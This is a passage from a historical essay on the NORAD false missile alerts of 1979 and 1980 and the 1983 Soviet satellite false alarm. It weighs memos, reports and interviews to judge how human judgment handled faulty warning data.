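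Officials in Washington disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. The Soviet news agency TASS soon published similar complaints, and Odom told Brzezinski in *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant for National Security* that Brezhnev's message was the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was about to decide whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom feared the Soviets would use the false alarm to turn the public against the missiles. He wanted a sharp reply, and Defense Department officials thought one draft of the reply was much too soft.

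Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet concern was natural. In an internal memo of 16 November (State Department 1979), he asked whether Americans would not worry too if a Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff". He also pointed out that false alerts "of this kind" were not rare, and wrote of "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

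In his draft reply to Brezhnev, Shulman wrote that the incident showed the safeguards worked reliably, and he agreed that there should be no such errors. But he objected to officials who treated a successful recovery as a reason not to worry about the next false alarm. He had some grounds to object, because the Mount Hebo radar had caused a threat assessment conference only five weeks earlier. It is uncertain whether Vance received the memo.

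The cable briefing NATO allies also supports Shulman's complaint. It called the procedures "effective, fast and correct" and attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan found that there had been no earlier alert and that the fighters had taken off because of the false warning itself. The cable therefore concealed one of the mistakes that Brown had just admitted to Carter.

Vance approved the sharper reply by accident and reportedly disliked it, but did not want to reopen the matter, according to the National Security Archive. On 4 December a State Department official gave it to the Soviet embassy. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control, but did not answer his point that there should be no errors. Two weeks later the Soviets responded that they had been expressing a "profound and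 natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

### A separate place to test

The most substantial repair was the separate test computer that NORAD had failed to get before the alert. In his letter of March 1980, Hartinger still listed it as work to be done. By May 1981, NORAD had a $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, outside Cheyenne Mountain. It was a working equivalent of the 427M system, with computers leased from Honeywell and some equipment bought from Ford Aerospace. Programmers could now develop software there and test it under heavy loads without using the computers that handled real warnings.

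GAO concluded that this kind of false alert should not happen again, because a change to the equipment had removed the connection through which the test data could pass. This is more convincing than Brown's rule about coordination, since it does not depend on knowing exactly how the data got through in 1979. The change came after human judgment had already caught the error once. GAO was less reassured than Brown about the danger in the meantime, and wrote that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 had "nearly caused an international crisis".

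## June 1980: the faulty-chip alerts

The next false alarms came on 3 June 1980 and again on 6 June, when faulty communications equipment at NORAD sent other command posts false reports of hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines both times. NORAD's separate test centre was still months from opening, but it would not have helped, because the error had nothing to do with test data.

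### Twos among the zeros

NORAD's equipment continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. According to Hart and Goldwater, these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. Zeros on the receiving display meant that the line was working and that there was no attack. Because the formats were the same, a single wrong digit could turn a routine line check into a report of an attack.

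The fault was in a multiplexer, a device that put the results from NORAD's warning computers into message form. One of its integrated circuits began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors occurred at random, affecting different command posts and different parts of the message. The official reports do not explain why the wrong digit was a 2, but 0 and 2 differ by a single bit in the usual binary codes for digits, so one bad bit would be enough.

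NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, and Brown told Carter on 7 June that no false data ever appeared on them (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Unlike in November 1979, when everyone saw the same false attack, the command responsible for judging the warning in June could not see the false warning and had no way of knowing what its equipment was sending.

The fault first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at about the same time the alternate command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared so quickly that nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Officers had some reason to treat the episode as a passing glitch. NORAD told the two senators that its computers or communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, although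 nobody had kept records.

The official explanation does not account for the figure of 9,000 or the 6 missiles that one display showed on 6 June, since neither number can be made from 2s and 0s. The circuit may sometimes have produced other digits, or the official account may be simplified.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

Hart and Goldwater put the first false warning of 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time. Most of the other times come from Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) and Brown's memo to Carter. The minutes in this table start at the first warning on SAC's display.

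| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Soon after | A display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
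| 18 | The false indications stop |
| About 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command starts to launch its airborne command post |
| About 28 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC officers phoned NORAD when the count jumped, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater describe this call before the order to start engines. If the events happened in that sequence, SAC's controller sounded the alarm just after hearing that NORAD saw nothing. Brown's memo does not mention the call, so the sequence is uncertain.

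SAC's display soon cleared. The SAC commander then told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defense secretary. The commander was only partly overruling a machine, because by then the display no longer showed an attack.

At Andrews Air Force Base, the crew of the president's airborne command post also began preparing for an emergency launch as soon as they received the first warning. By the time the aircraft had taxied into position, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the senior watch officer told the crew to wait there.

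By the time of the missile display conference, the command posts were convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless escalated to a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater explain as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference also triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the call, when NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. It is the only aircraft known to have taken off because of the false alarm.

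Budura's chronology also records that, about 28 minutes after the first warning, the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported indications of submarine-launched missiles. Nobody seems to have taken this as confirmation of an attack, and NORAD gave its formal verdict at about the same time. Such a report from a separate headquarters could have been harder to dismiss if it had come earlier in the alarm.

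### The repeat on 6 June

NORAD's engineers tried to reproduce the error by running the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. They also installed software meant to recognise and stop false messages. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the software did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and the display in Maryland showed 2,020.

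SAC again ordered its crews to start engines within about two minutes, even though a special telephone link between SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon, known as Voice Tell, had been introduced as a precaution after the first alert. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski forwarded, the link would let officers override false computer warnings if necessary. It may have helped them settle the matter quickly, but the bomber crews still left their quarters.

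NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference ended after about four minutes. The false numbers continued for another ten minutes while engineers looked for the cause. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

On 6 June, Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that officers had dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference and that the president's command aircraft had not moved. GAO later listed one for that day, but this is probably a mistake, because Budura's chronology and Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences both agree with Odom.

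The officers in the command posts handled the second alert much better than the first. They recognised the fault and did not convene the kind of conference that had led to an aircraft taking off three days earlier. But SAC's response in the first two minutes was almost the same, because the controller's instructions had not changed.

### Why officers rejected the data

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false.

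Most importantly, the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Brown wrote that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. SAC had no direct feed from the northern BMEWS radars, but 2,020 ICBMs should have appeared on its satellite display well before any radar could detect them.

The supposed attack also made no sense. The warnings showed two missiles, then 200, then none, and a few minutes later SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles of a different kind. The report that 220 ICBMs had already landed was especially easy to doubt, because nobody had reported an explosion.

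Finally, the command posts were receiving different numbers. Messages from NORAD about a real attack should have given all of them the same information.

The strange pattern and the disagreement between displays were lucky results of a random fault. If the circuit had put the same believable number into every message, officers would have had only the sensor data to show that it was false. The November 1979 alert was closer to that case, because every command post saw the same realistic simulation. The June alerts are a weaker test of human judgment than the November one because the false attack was less convincing.

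### Starting engines on any indication

SAC's controller was still under a standing instruction to alert bomber crews on any indication of attack, so he did not need to believe the warning to send them to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that SAC took such precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The controller followed the instruction literally, and on both days the crews ran their engines.

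The rule existed because bombers on the ground were vulnerable. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) reminded Carter that SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, so crews had to react to any missile warning, however unlikely the attack might later seem. Brown added that starting engines was a much smaller step than the old airborne alert, and that crews often practised it.

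Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert too, but they listed a change to the rule among the main corrections. Under most conditions, the controller now had to compare the data from NORAD with data directly from the sensors. Budura describes the change more specifically, saying that SAC would not raise its alert until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or SAC received direct sensor data.

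The new rule would have prevented both engine starts if the controller had followed it. It mostly replaced one instruction with a better one, so it gave him little more freedom to use his judgment. It also slightly increased the risk of a late response to a real attack, especially if the direct links had failed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had trouble making the new procedures clear, or expected to. They sent the commands a clarifying message on 12 June and went over the procedures in a conference call the next day, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). Censors have removed the details from the declassified version.

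### How close was it to war?

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the United States had been close to nuclear war. They wrote that the system's electronics had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. The sequence of events supports them, since the alarm never led to a missile attack conference and no SAC aircraft even taxied.

Their verdict is about an American decision to attack, though, not about how the Soviet Union might have reacted to an American alert. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers could see the American preparations and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. When the Soviet ambassador brought up the alerts on 16 June, Secretary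 of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgment prevented any danger of war. Muskie could fairly say this of the American side, but he could not vouch for the officers in Moscow.

Hart and Goldwater were less confident about what would happen in a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had decided that the data were false. If real missiles had followed the false data, the officers might have been so busy tracing the fault that they missed the attack or reacted too late. This possibility was why the senators had doubts about checklists and training.

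This worry is serious because two of the officers' reasons for rejecting the June warnings could also have applied to a real attack. If a faulty circuit had corrupted genuine warning messages, the numbers could also have changed without a clear pattern and differed between command posts. Only the sensors would have shown that missiles were coming. An officer who had learned in June to distrust inconsistent displays might have dismissed a real warning.

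By the time of the second alert, the officers knew that NORAD's messages were unreliable. This made it easier for them to reject another false warning, but it would also have made it harder to believe a true one. Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause someone to ignore a real one.

In his 1985 testimony, Bowsher described the false warnings of that period in more alarming terms than the senators had, saying they had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". He did not specify which reactions he meant, so his remark is hard to compare with the detailed record of June 1980. Bombers with their engines running are closer to taking off, but they are still a long way from attacking.

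### A circuit that would not fail again

In a memo to Carter on 7 June, Brown wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious". But in his 13 June memo, where he ruled out any irretrievable step, he also wrote that he expected the human safeguards to catch all false alerts, whatever caused them.

That expectation went beyond his evidence. As in November, he was generalising from favourable conditions, which this time included false messages that were often absurd.

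Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the false display. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the systems were connected, but that this did not seem to explain their behaviour, and that nobody yet knew the trigger. The incident had worried the Defense Department enough for William Perry, one of its senior officials, to lead a panel of experts on a wider review.

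By mid-June a task force had identified a 46-cent circuit as the likely cause, though not with complete certainty. On 12 July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this.

The National Security Archive notes an apparent conflict with the Senate report, which says that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June. Both statements can be true. The error returned while the whole system was running that day, but the suspected circuit may have worked normally when engineers tested it later. Intermittent faults often disappear during testing.

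Investigators also examined silver tarnish on the circuit's pins, but Texas Instruments, a private laboratory in Colorado and the Air Force Academy each concluded that it had not contributed to the failure. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, agreed but still concluded that the circuit was the cause. The evidence against the circuit was therefore fairly strong, although the tests did not show why it had failed.

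Brown concluded that replacing the circuit would not be enough. In July he told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause the next false alert, and that they had to keep trusting the "human element" of the system.

### The 3 a.m. telephone call

A well-known account of the false alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. In his telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to make sure that SAC was launching its planes and to call back with confirmation of the attack. Odom called again and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone President Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

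Accounts differ on the date of the call. The National Security Archive (in 2012) and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) put it on 9 November 1979, but a nearly identical article by Kimball gives 3 June 1980. According to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski himself told Politico in a 2013 interview that it was 19 November 1979, ten days after the November alert.

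The details fit June better than November. The first false warning on 3 June came at about 2:26 a.m., and SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Those numbers are close to the two in the story, and they add up to 2,220. The November display showed 1,400. Odom was also following events in June, and the National Security Archive quotes his remark about the conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

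Carter's reaction to the November alert is another reason to doubt the earlier date. He wrote on Brown's memo that the alert "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. If Brzezinski had come within a minute of phoning Carter about retaliation, he would probably have told him that day. But Carter may only have been complaining that Brown had not told him.

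But the June date also has a problem. The threat assessment conference began about 24 minutes after the first warning, when the false displays had stopped and staff at the command posts no longer believed them. If Odom first learned of the alarm from that conference, he should have heard that it was false and would have had no reason to report a growing attack. He may have received an earlier call, but there is no clear evidence that he did. Neither Brzezinski's memo of 5 June nor Odom's of 6 June mentions waking Brzezinski on 3 June.

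Odom certainly received an early-morning call on 3 October 1979, about the single false missile off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought him into a conference too. Brzezinski or Gates may later have combined several episodes, since the story has the hour and missile counts of June 1980 but gives an exercise tape as the cause, as popular accounts of November 1979 do.

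If the call took place, 3 June is the most likely date. The details are too uncertain to show that Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter. If they are true, a senior adviser was preparing to recommend retaliation while duty officers already had good reasons to think the warning was false.

### Repairs

NORAD first moved its warning messages to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty equipment, but NORAD lost some of the displays that it used to analyse an attack in detail. Engineers then made more lasting changes:

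- They changed the line-check message so that it reported only the condition of the link and had no spaces for numbers of missiles.
- They added programs that followed each message through the equipment and checked that the outgoing version matched the original.
- They gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a missile warning went out.
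- They checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected the errors they found.

The engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect corrupted messages. The sending computer calculates a short number from each message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and the results should differ if a 0 has become a 2 along the way. The check works only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part.

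These repairs were better than only replacing the circuit because the new software checks on outgoing messages could also catch errors from other components. GAO attributed the June alerts to the lack of such checks. It also reported that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. The commander could stop a false message before it reached the other command posts, but might also delay a true one.

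In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in the days after the second alert, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, as its head, partly to keep him from criticising the administration that summer. Odom also wanted forces that could survive an attack and respond when the president chose, instead of within the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". With more time, a president would depend less on a few duty officers recognising a false warning at once.

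Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war because he thought it might help politically, according to Odom's *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980). Odom noted that the Defense Department had already conducted a large study.

In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that the computers at NORAD and the other three command posts still processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from identical sensor readings. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 but had removed only about half of the differences. An officer comparing two displays, as SAC's new rule required, might therefore find that they disagreed even during a real attack. Bowsher added that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alerts, but that false events continued.

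## September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the American alerts of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked normally and the false data came from equipment later in the warning system. In 1983, a satellite had detected a bright infrared source, so officers could not reject the alarm just by comparing the computer's report with the sensor data.

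### Watching the edge of the Earth

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Pavel Podvig, 2002) gives the fullest technical account of it. Each satellite carried an infrared sensor behind a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Smaller telescopes sent the operators a wide-angle picture in infrared and visible light, which they could use as an additional check.

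The first Oko satellites could not distinguish a missile's plume from the Earth's surface, where sunlit clouds and snow are also bright. The designers therefore had them view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. At that angle, a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space, as PBS explains. The angle also dimmed reflections from clouds and snow, because sunlight reflected near the edge passes through a lot of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs much of the infrared.

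Each satellite got this view from a very elongated orbit that took it from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to about 39,700 kilometres and back twice a day. It could detect a launch only when it was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile, or about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore needed at least four satellites. The full design had nine, partly so that several could observe the same missile fields at once, which made the sun less likely to blind them all.

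Western analysts usually attributed the grazing angle to poor Soviet sensors. Podvig thinks practical reasons were about as important. A satellite that stayed above one point on the equator and looked straight down at the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations in the Soviet Union. It would also have cost more to launch, and the early satellites lasted only about two years on average. The military also did not need Oko to detect missiles from submarines, because it did not consider those missiles alone a serious threat to its strategic forces.

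The system had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a self-destruct charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites were destroyed this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Of the two satellites launched that year before the September alarm, one never reached its working orbit and the other failed within four months.

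### Sunlight on high clouds

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the best reconstruction of the alarm and identifies the satellite on watch as Cosmos 1382. When the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major ICBM field, would have pointed at the sun.

They think there were scattered high clouds above Malmstrom. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted more like mirrors and sent far more light towards the sensor. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air to absorb the light. The grazing angle, which the designers had chosen partly to suppress reflected sunlight, made the reflection much stronger in this case. As different clouds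 caught the light, the computer reported one launch, then another, and eventually five.

The alignment is the stronger part of this explanation, because outsiders can track satellites and calculate the sun's position. The clouds are a guess, as Forden and colleagues acknowledge. But a Soviet investigation reportedly reached a similar conclusion, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections but failed. Cosmos 1382 kept working for about another year, so the satellite was probably sound.

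The timing also fits, because Oko formally entered service in December 1982. This was its first September on full duty, so its operators may never have encountered the alignment before.

### Petrov's shift

Petrov was 44 and on a 12-hour overnight shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, retells the night from *The Dead Hand* by David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov. After a few quiet hours, a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. When it reported more missiles, the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and Petrov's team began to panic.

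The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a launch. Petrov telephoned the next command centre up the chain and reported that he judged the alarm to be false.

The computer's high rating had the same weakness as the near-certain attack warning that the rising moon triggered at the Greenland radar in 1960. The crew's equipment check could not rule out this kind of error, because a program can run exactly as written and still misclassify an unfamiliar signal.

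In a popular version of the story, Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. Kimball writes that Petrov later reported defying protocol and refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, and PBS also says that he refused to pass it on. This is probably wrong. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the system sent the alarm up the chain automatically. There were three levels above Serpukhov-15:

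1. the command post of the early-warning army, which ran both the satellites and the warning radars;
2. the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces;
3. the central command post of the General Staff, which could start the procedure for retaliation.

The initial alarm apparently reached all three. Forden and colleagues had suspected this in 2000, because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. Petrov therefore could not stop the computer's warning from going out, and he overruled it by sending his own assessment afterward.

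### Thirty years of interviews

No log, recording or investigation report from that night is publicly available. Podvig describes documents on Soviet nuclear accidents in general as virtually nonexistent, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. By contrast, historians of the American alerts of 1979 and 1980 have memos written within days of the events.

The story first came out in 1993, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described the alarm and Petrov's part in it. He is the most important witness apart from Petrov because he held a senior post and spoke before Petrov became famous. According to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the Washington Post published an account in 1999. Hoffman interviewed Petrov in January 2006, more than 22 years after the alarm. One semi-official Russian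 history puts the alarm in July 1983, probably by mistake.

The harshest critique of Petrov's account is *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Russian think tank. It points out that his interviews contradict one another. In some he said he was forbidden to use what the screen operators told him, and in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. He also described a red button at the control post, under a sealed metal cap and not wired to anything. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told the article's author that no such button ever existed.

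The article is openly hostile and calls the coverage of Petrov propaganda. Its main witness, Lata, answered questions by letter in 2020, and the article does not say that he was at Serpukhov-15 that night. The contradictions it identifies are still a good reason to be cautious about the details, but they matter less for the central facts, which Votintsev's account also supports.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
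|---|---|---|
| The satellite system gave a serious false alarm | Votintsev, Petrov and Russian histories | Strong |
| Reflected sunlight caused it | The reported Soviet finding and the satellite's orbit | Fairly strong |
| Petrov reported that the alarm was false | Petrov and Votintsev | Fairly strong |
| The crew panicked, and the computer gave a high reliability rating | Petrov's later interviews | Plausible, but mostly from one witness |
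| Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors | Popular retellings | Weak |

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His superiors had repeatedly told him that the United States would begin with a massive strike to overwhelm Soviet forces. Five missiles could not do that, and they would provoke devastating retaliation.

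This is a good argument against a planned American attack, but it does not rule out an accidental or unauthorised launch. Oko also could not detect missiles from submarines, so the five launches on Petrov's screen could have accompanied a larger attack from the sea. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed an attack of only five missiles, a great many people could have died, but most of the Soviet arsenal would have survived. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident.

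Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. The history of Oko's satellites shows that he was right to, and Podvig writes that operators widely regarded Soviet warning systems as unreliable. A new system may still detect a real missile, so distrust alone wasn't enough to judge the alarm false. It was a much stronger reason when combined with the small number of missiles reported.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the system falsely reports a handful of missiles once a year, the chance of an American attack in a given year is 1 in 100, and only 1 in 100 attacks would begin with so few missiles. A report of five missiles is then about 10,000 times more likely to be false than real. Even if international tension raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10, the report is still about 1,000 times more likely to be false.

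Suppose instead that the display shows hundreds of missiles, and that the system makes this larger error only once in ten years. The warning is still about ten times more likely to be false than real in the calm year, but in the tense year the two are about equally likely. Petrov's judgment therefore depended heavily on how few clouds happened to reflect sunlight. PBS suggests that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

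The silence of the radars was a weaker reason to doubt the alarm than it may seem. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact. A missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the radars would have shown nothing for at least about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his commanders after two minutes. If so, the radars could not yet have helped him. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives their silence as one of his grounds for doubt, but also says that they would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. The radars more likely confirmed a decision he had already made.

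The two-minute figure also complicates the argument about five missiles. Podvig says the reports of several launches came a few minutes after the first report. If Petrov was counting the two minutes from the first siren, he may have made his initial call before the total reached five. But he may have been counting from a later alarm, or have called more than once. The interviews are not precise enough to settle this.

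The operators' failure to see a launch was better evidence in those first minutes, because a burning missile should have been visible. But the pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were not fully independent evidence. Nobody has published how reliably the operators could see a real plume in such difficult light.

Podvig adds that, by Petrov's account, a surprise attack seemed unlikely despite the tension. Soviet planners generally expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and neither was under way.

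Petrov told RFE/RL, "I had a funny feeling in my gut", and said that he hadn't wanted to make a mistake. He did not claim to have been certain. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also describes him as a duty officer who trusted his "gut feeling". That is consistent with the other reasons, because an experienced person may sense that something is wrong before working out why. But people often tidy up their reasons afterwards, and Petrov was describing his decades later, so it is impossible to know which mattered most to him at the time.

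He nevertheless gave his superiors a clear verdict. They knew less about the satellites than he did, and it is not known whether he told them how unsure he was. If he did not, they would have treated his report as stronger evidence than it was.

### Would Moscow have launched?

Many people believe that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. *Stanislav Petrov*, a short biography from the US National Park Service, credits him with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, argued that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if told that an attack was under way and that they had only a couple of minutes to respond. On this view, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the false warning could have reached the leadership.

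The politics of 1983 make this easier to believe. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, Flight 007, three weeks before the alarm, and Moscow was worried about NATO's coming Able Archer exercise. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. Yuri Andropov had set that objective as head of the KGB, and by 1983 he was leading the country. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that of the Soviet leaders he served under, probably only Andropov believed a surprise attack could come at any moment.

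These documents are good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but they do not show how those leaders would have responded to a warning of five missiles. Andropov had also told an East German minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. KGB instructions from February 1983 warned that an attack might be disguised as an exercise, but they also said that the West would need substantial time to prepare after deciding to strike. A warning without any signs of preparation should therefore have looked suspicious.

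Podvig thinks Petrov acted well, but he also thinks a launch was extremely unlikely. Petrov could not order or veto a launch, and three command centres would still have had to assess the alarm. PIR Center notes that the main warning centre was supposed to compare the alarm with data from other sensors before anyone informed the leadership.

Podvig argues, more importantly, that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. In the late 1960s a high-level commission considered that policy, and the government chose instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. One reason was that American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Another was that the Soviet Union had no radars close enough to the United States to confirm an attack early. Satellites gave earlier notice of a launch, but leaders who wanted radar confirmation would still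 have had very little time left.

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. As Podvig reconstructs the procedure, this would have had to happen first:

1. The General Staff's duty officer validates the alarm and connects the political and military leaders in a conference call.
2. The leaders agree to send a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order.
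3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

It is not known exactly who had to join the call, but Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. The leaders also had less reason to hurry than Blair assumes. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

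If Podvig is right, the worst likely result of the September alarm was a preliminary command. Podvig says the threshold for sending one was not prohibitively high, because it was not an order to fire. It would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch and given a reserve command post authority to fire if it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. This arrangement was connected with the Perimeter system.

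Earlier false alarms give some idea of how the higher command posts behaved. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without warning his superiors. It generated a simulated attack from China that appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm started the procedure for retaliation.

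In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile-force command centres an automatic order to go on alert. All of them recognised it as a mistake except one division, which followed the order literally and put its unit on alert.

These cases support Podvig's argument, because other people caught the errors without Petrov. But in January 1978, the early-warning army called off the alarm only about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land. In a tenser year, with less time or a more convincing warning, its officers might not have finished checking before the leaders had to respond.

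Podvig's evidence also has gaps, since he relies on a few documents, interviews with people who knew the Soviet system, and books by former officers. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the September alarm, but with so few records this does not prove much. He also accepts that the system made launch on warning technically possible. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was changing its plans so that it could launch while an attack was still in progress, although this too would have required nuclear explosions first. Writing together in 2000, Podvig, Forden and Postol considered the launch authority arrangements of the time unclear.

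Lata went further than Podvig, telling PIR Center that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet part of the system for controlling nuclear forces. If so, the alarm could hardly have led to a launch. But the military had formally accepted Oko for service nine months earlier, and Podvig finds that the alarm apparently reached the General Staff. Lata may have meant that commanders did not yet trust the system in practice.

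Podvig's argument is stronger overall. For Blair to be right, the leaders would have had to abandon their retaliation procedure and fire on a warning from one new sensor system. Podvig assumes only that they would have waited, and before long the radars would have failed to find any missiles. If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, the most likely result would have been a tense quarter of an hour in several command centres, perhaps with Soviet forces at higher readiness. His decision probably prevented that and reduced the risk that some other mistake would make the alarm look real.

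### The reprimand and the satellites

The military took the alarm seriously enough to set up a high-level commission, which reported to the minister of defence. The minister is also said to have spoken sternly to the system's chief designer, so Petrov was not the only person who had to answer for the incident.

Petrov told RFE/RL that his superiors questioned him intensely, then praised him and promised him a reward, which he never received. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him, and he retired early. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. He also said that the false alarm and later faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

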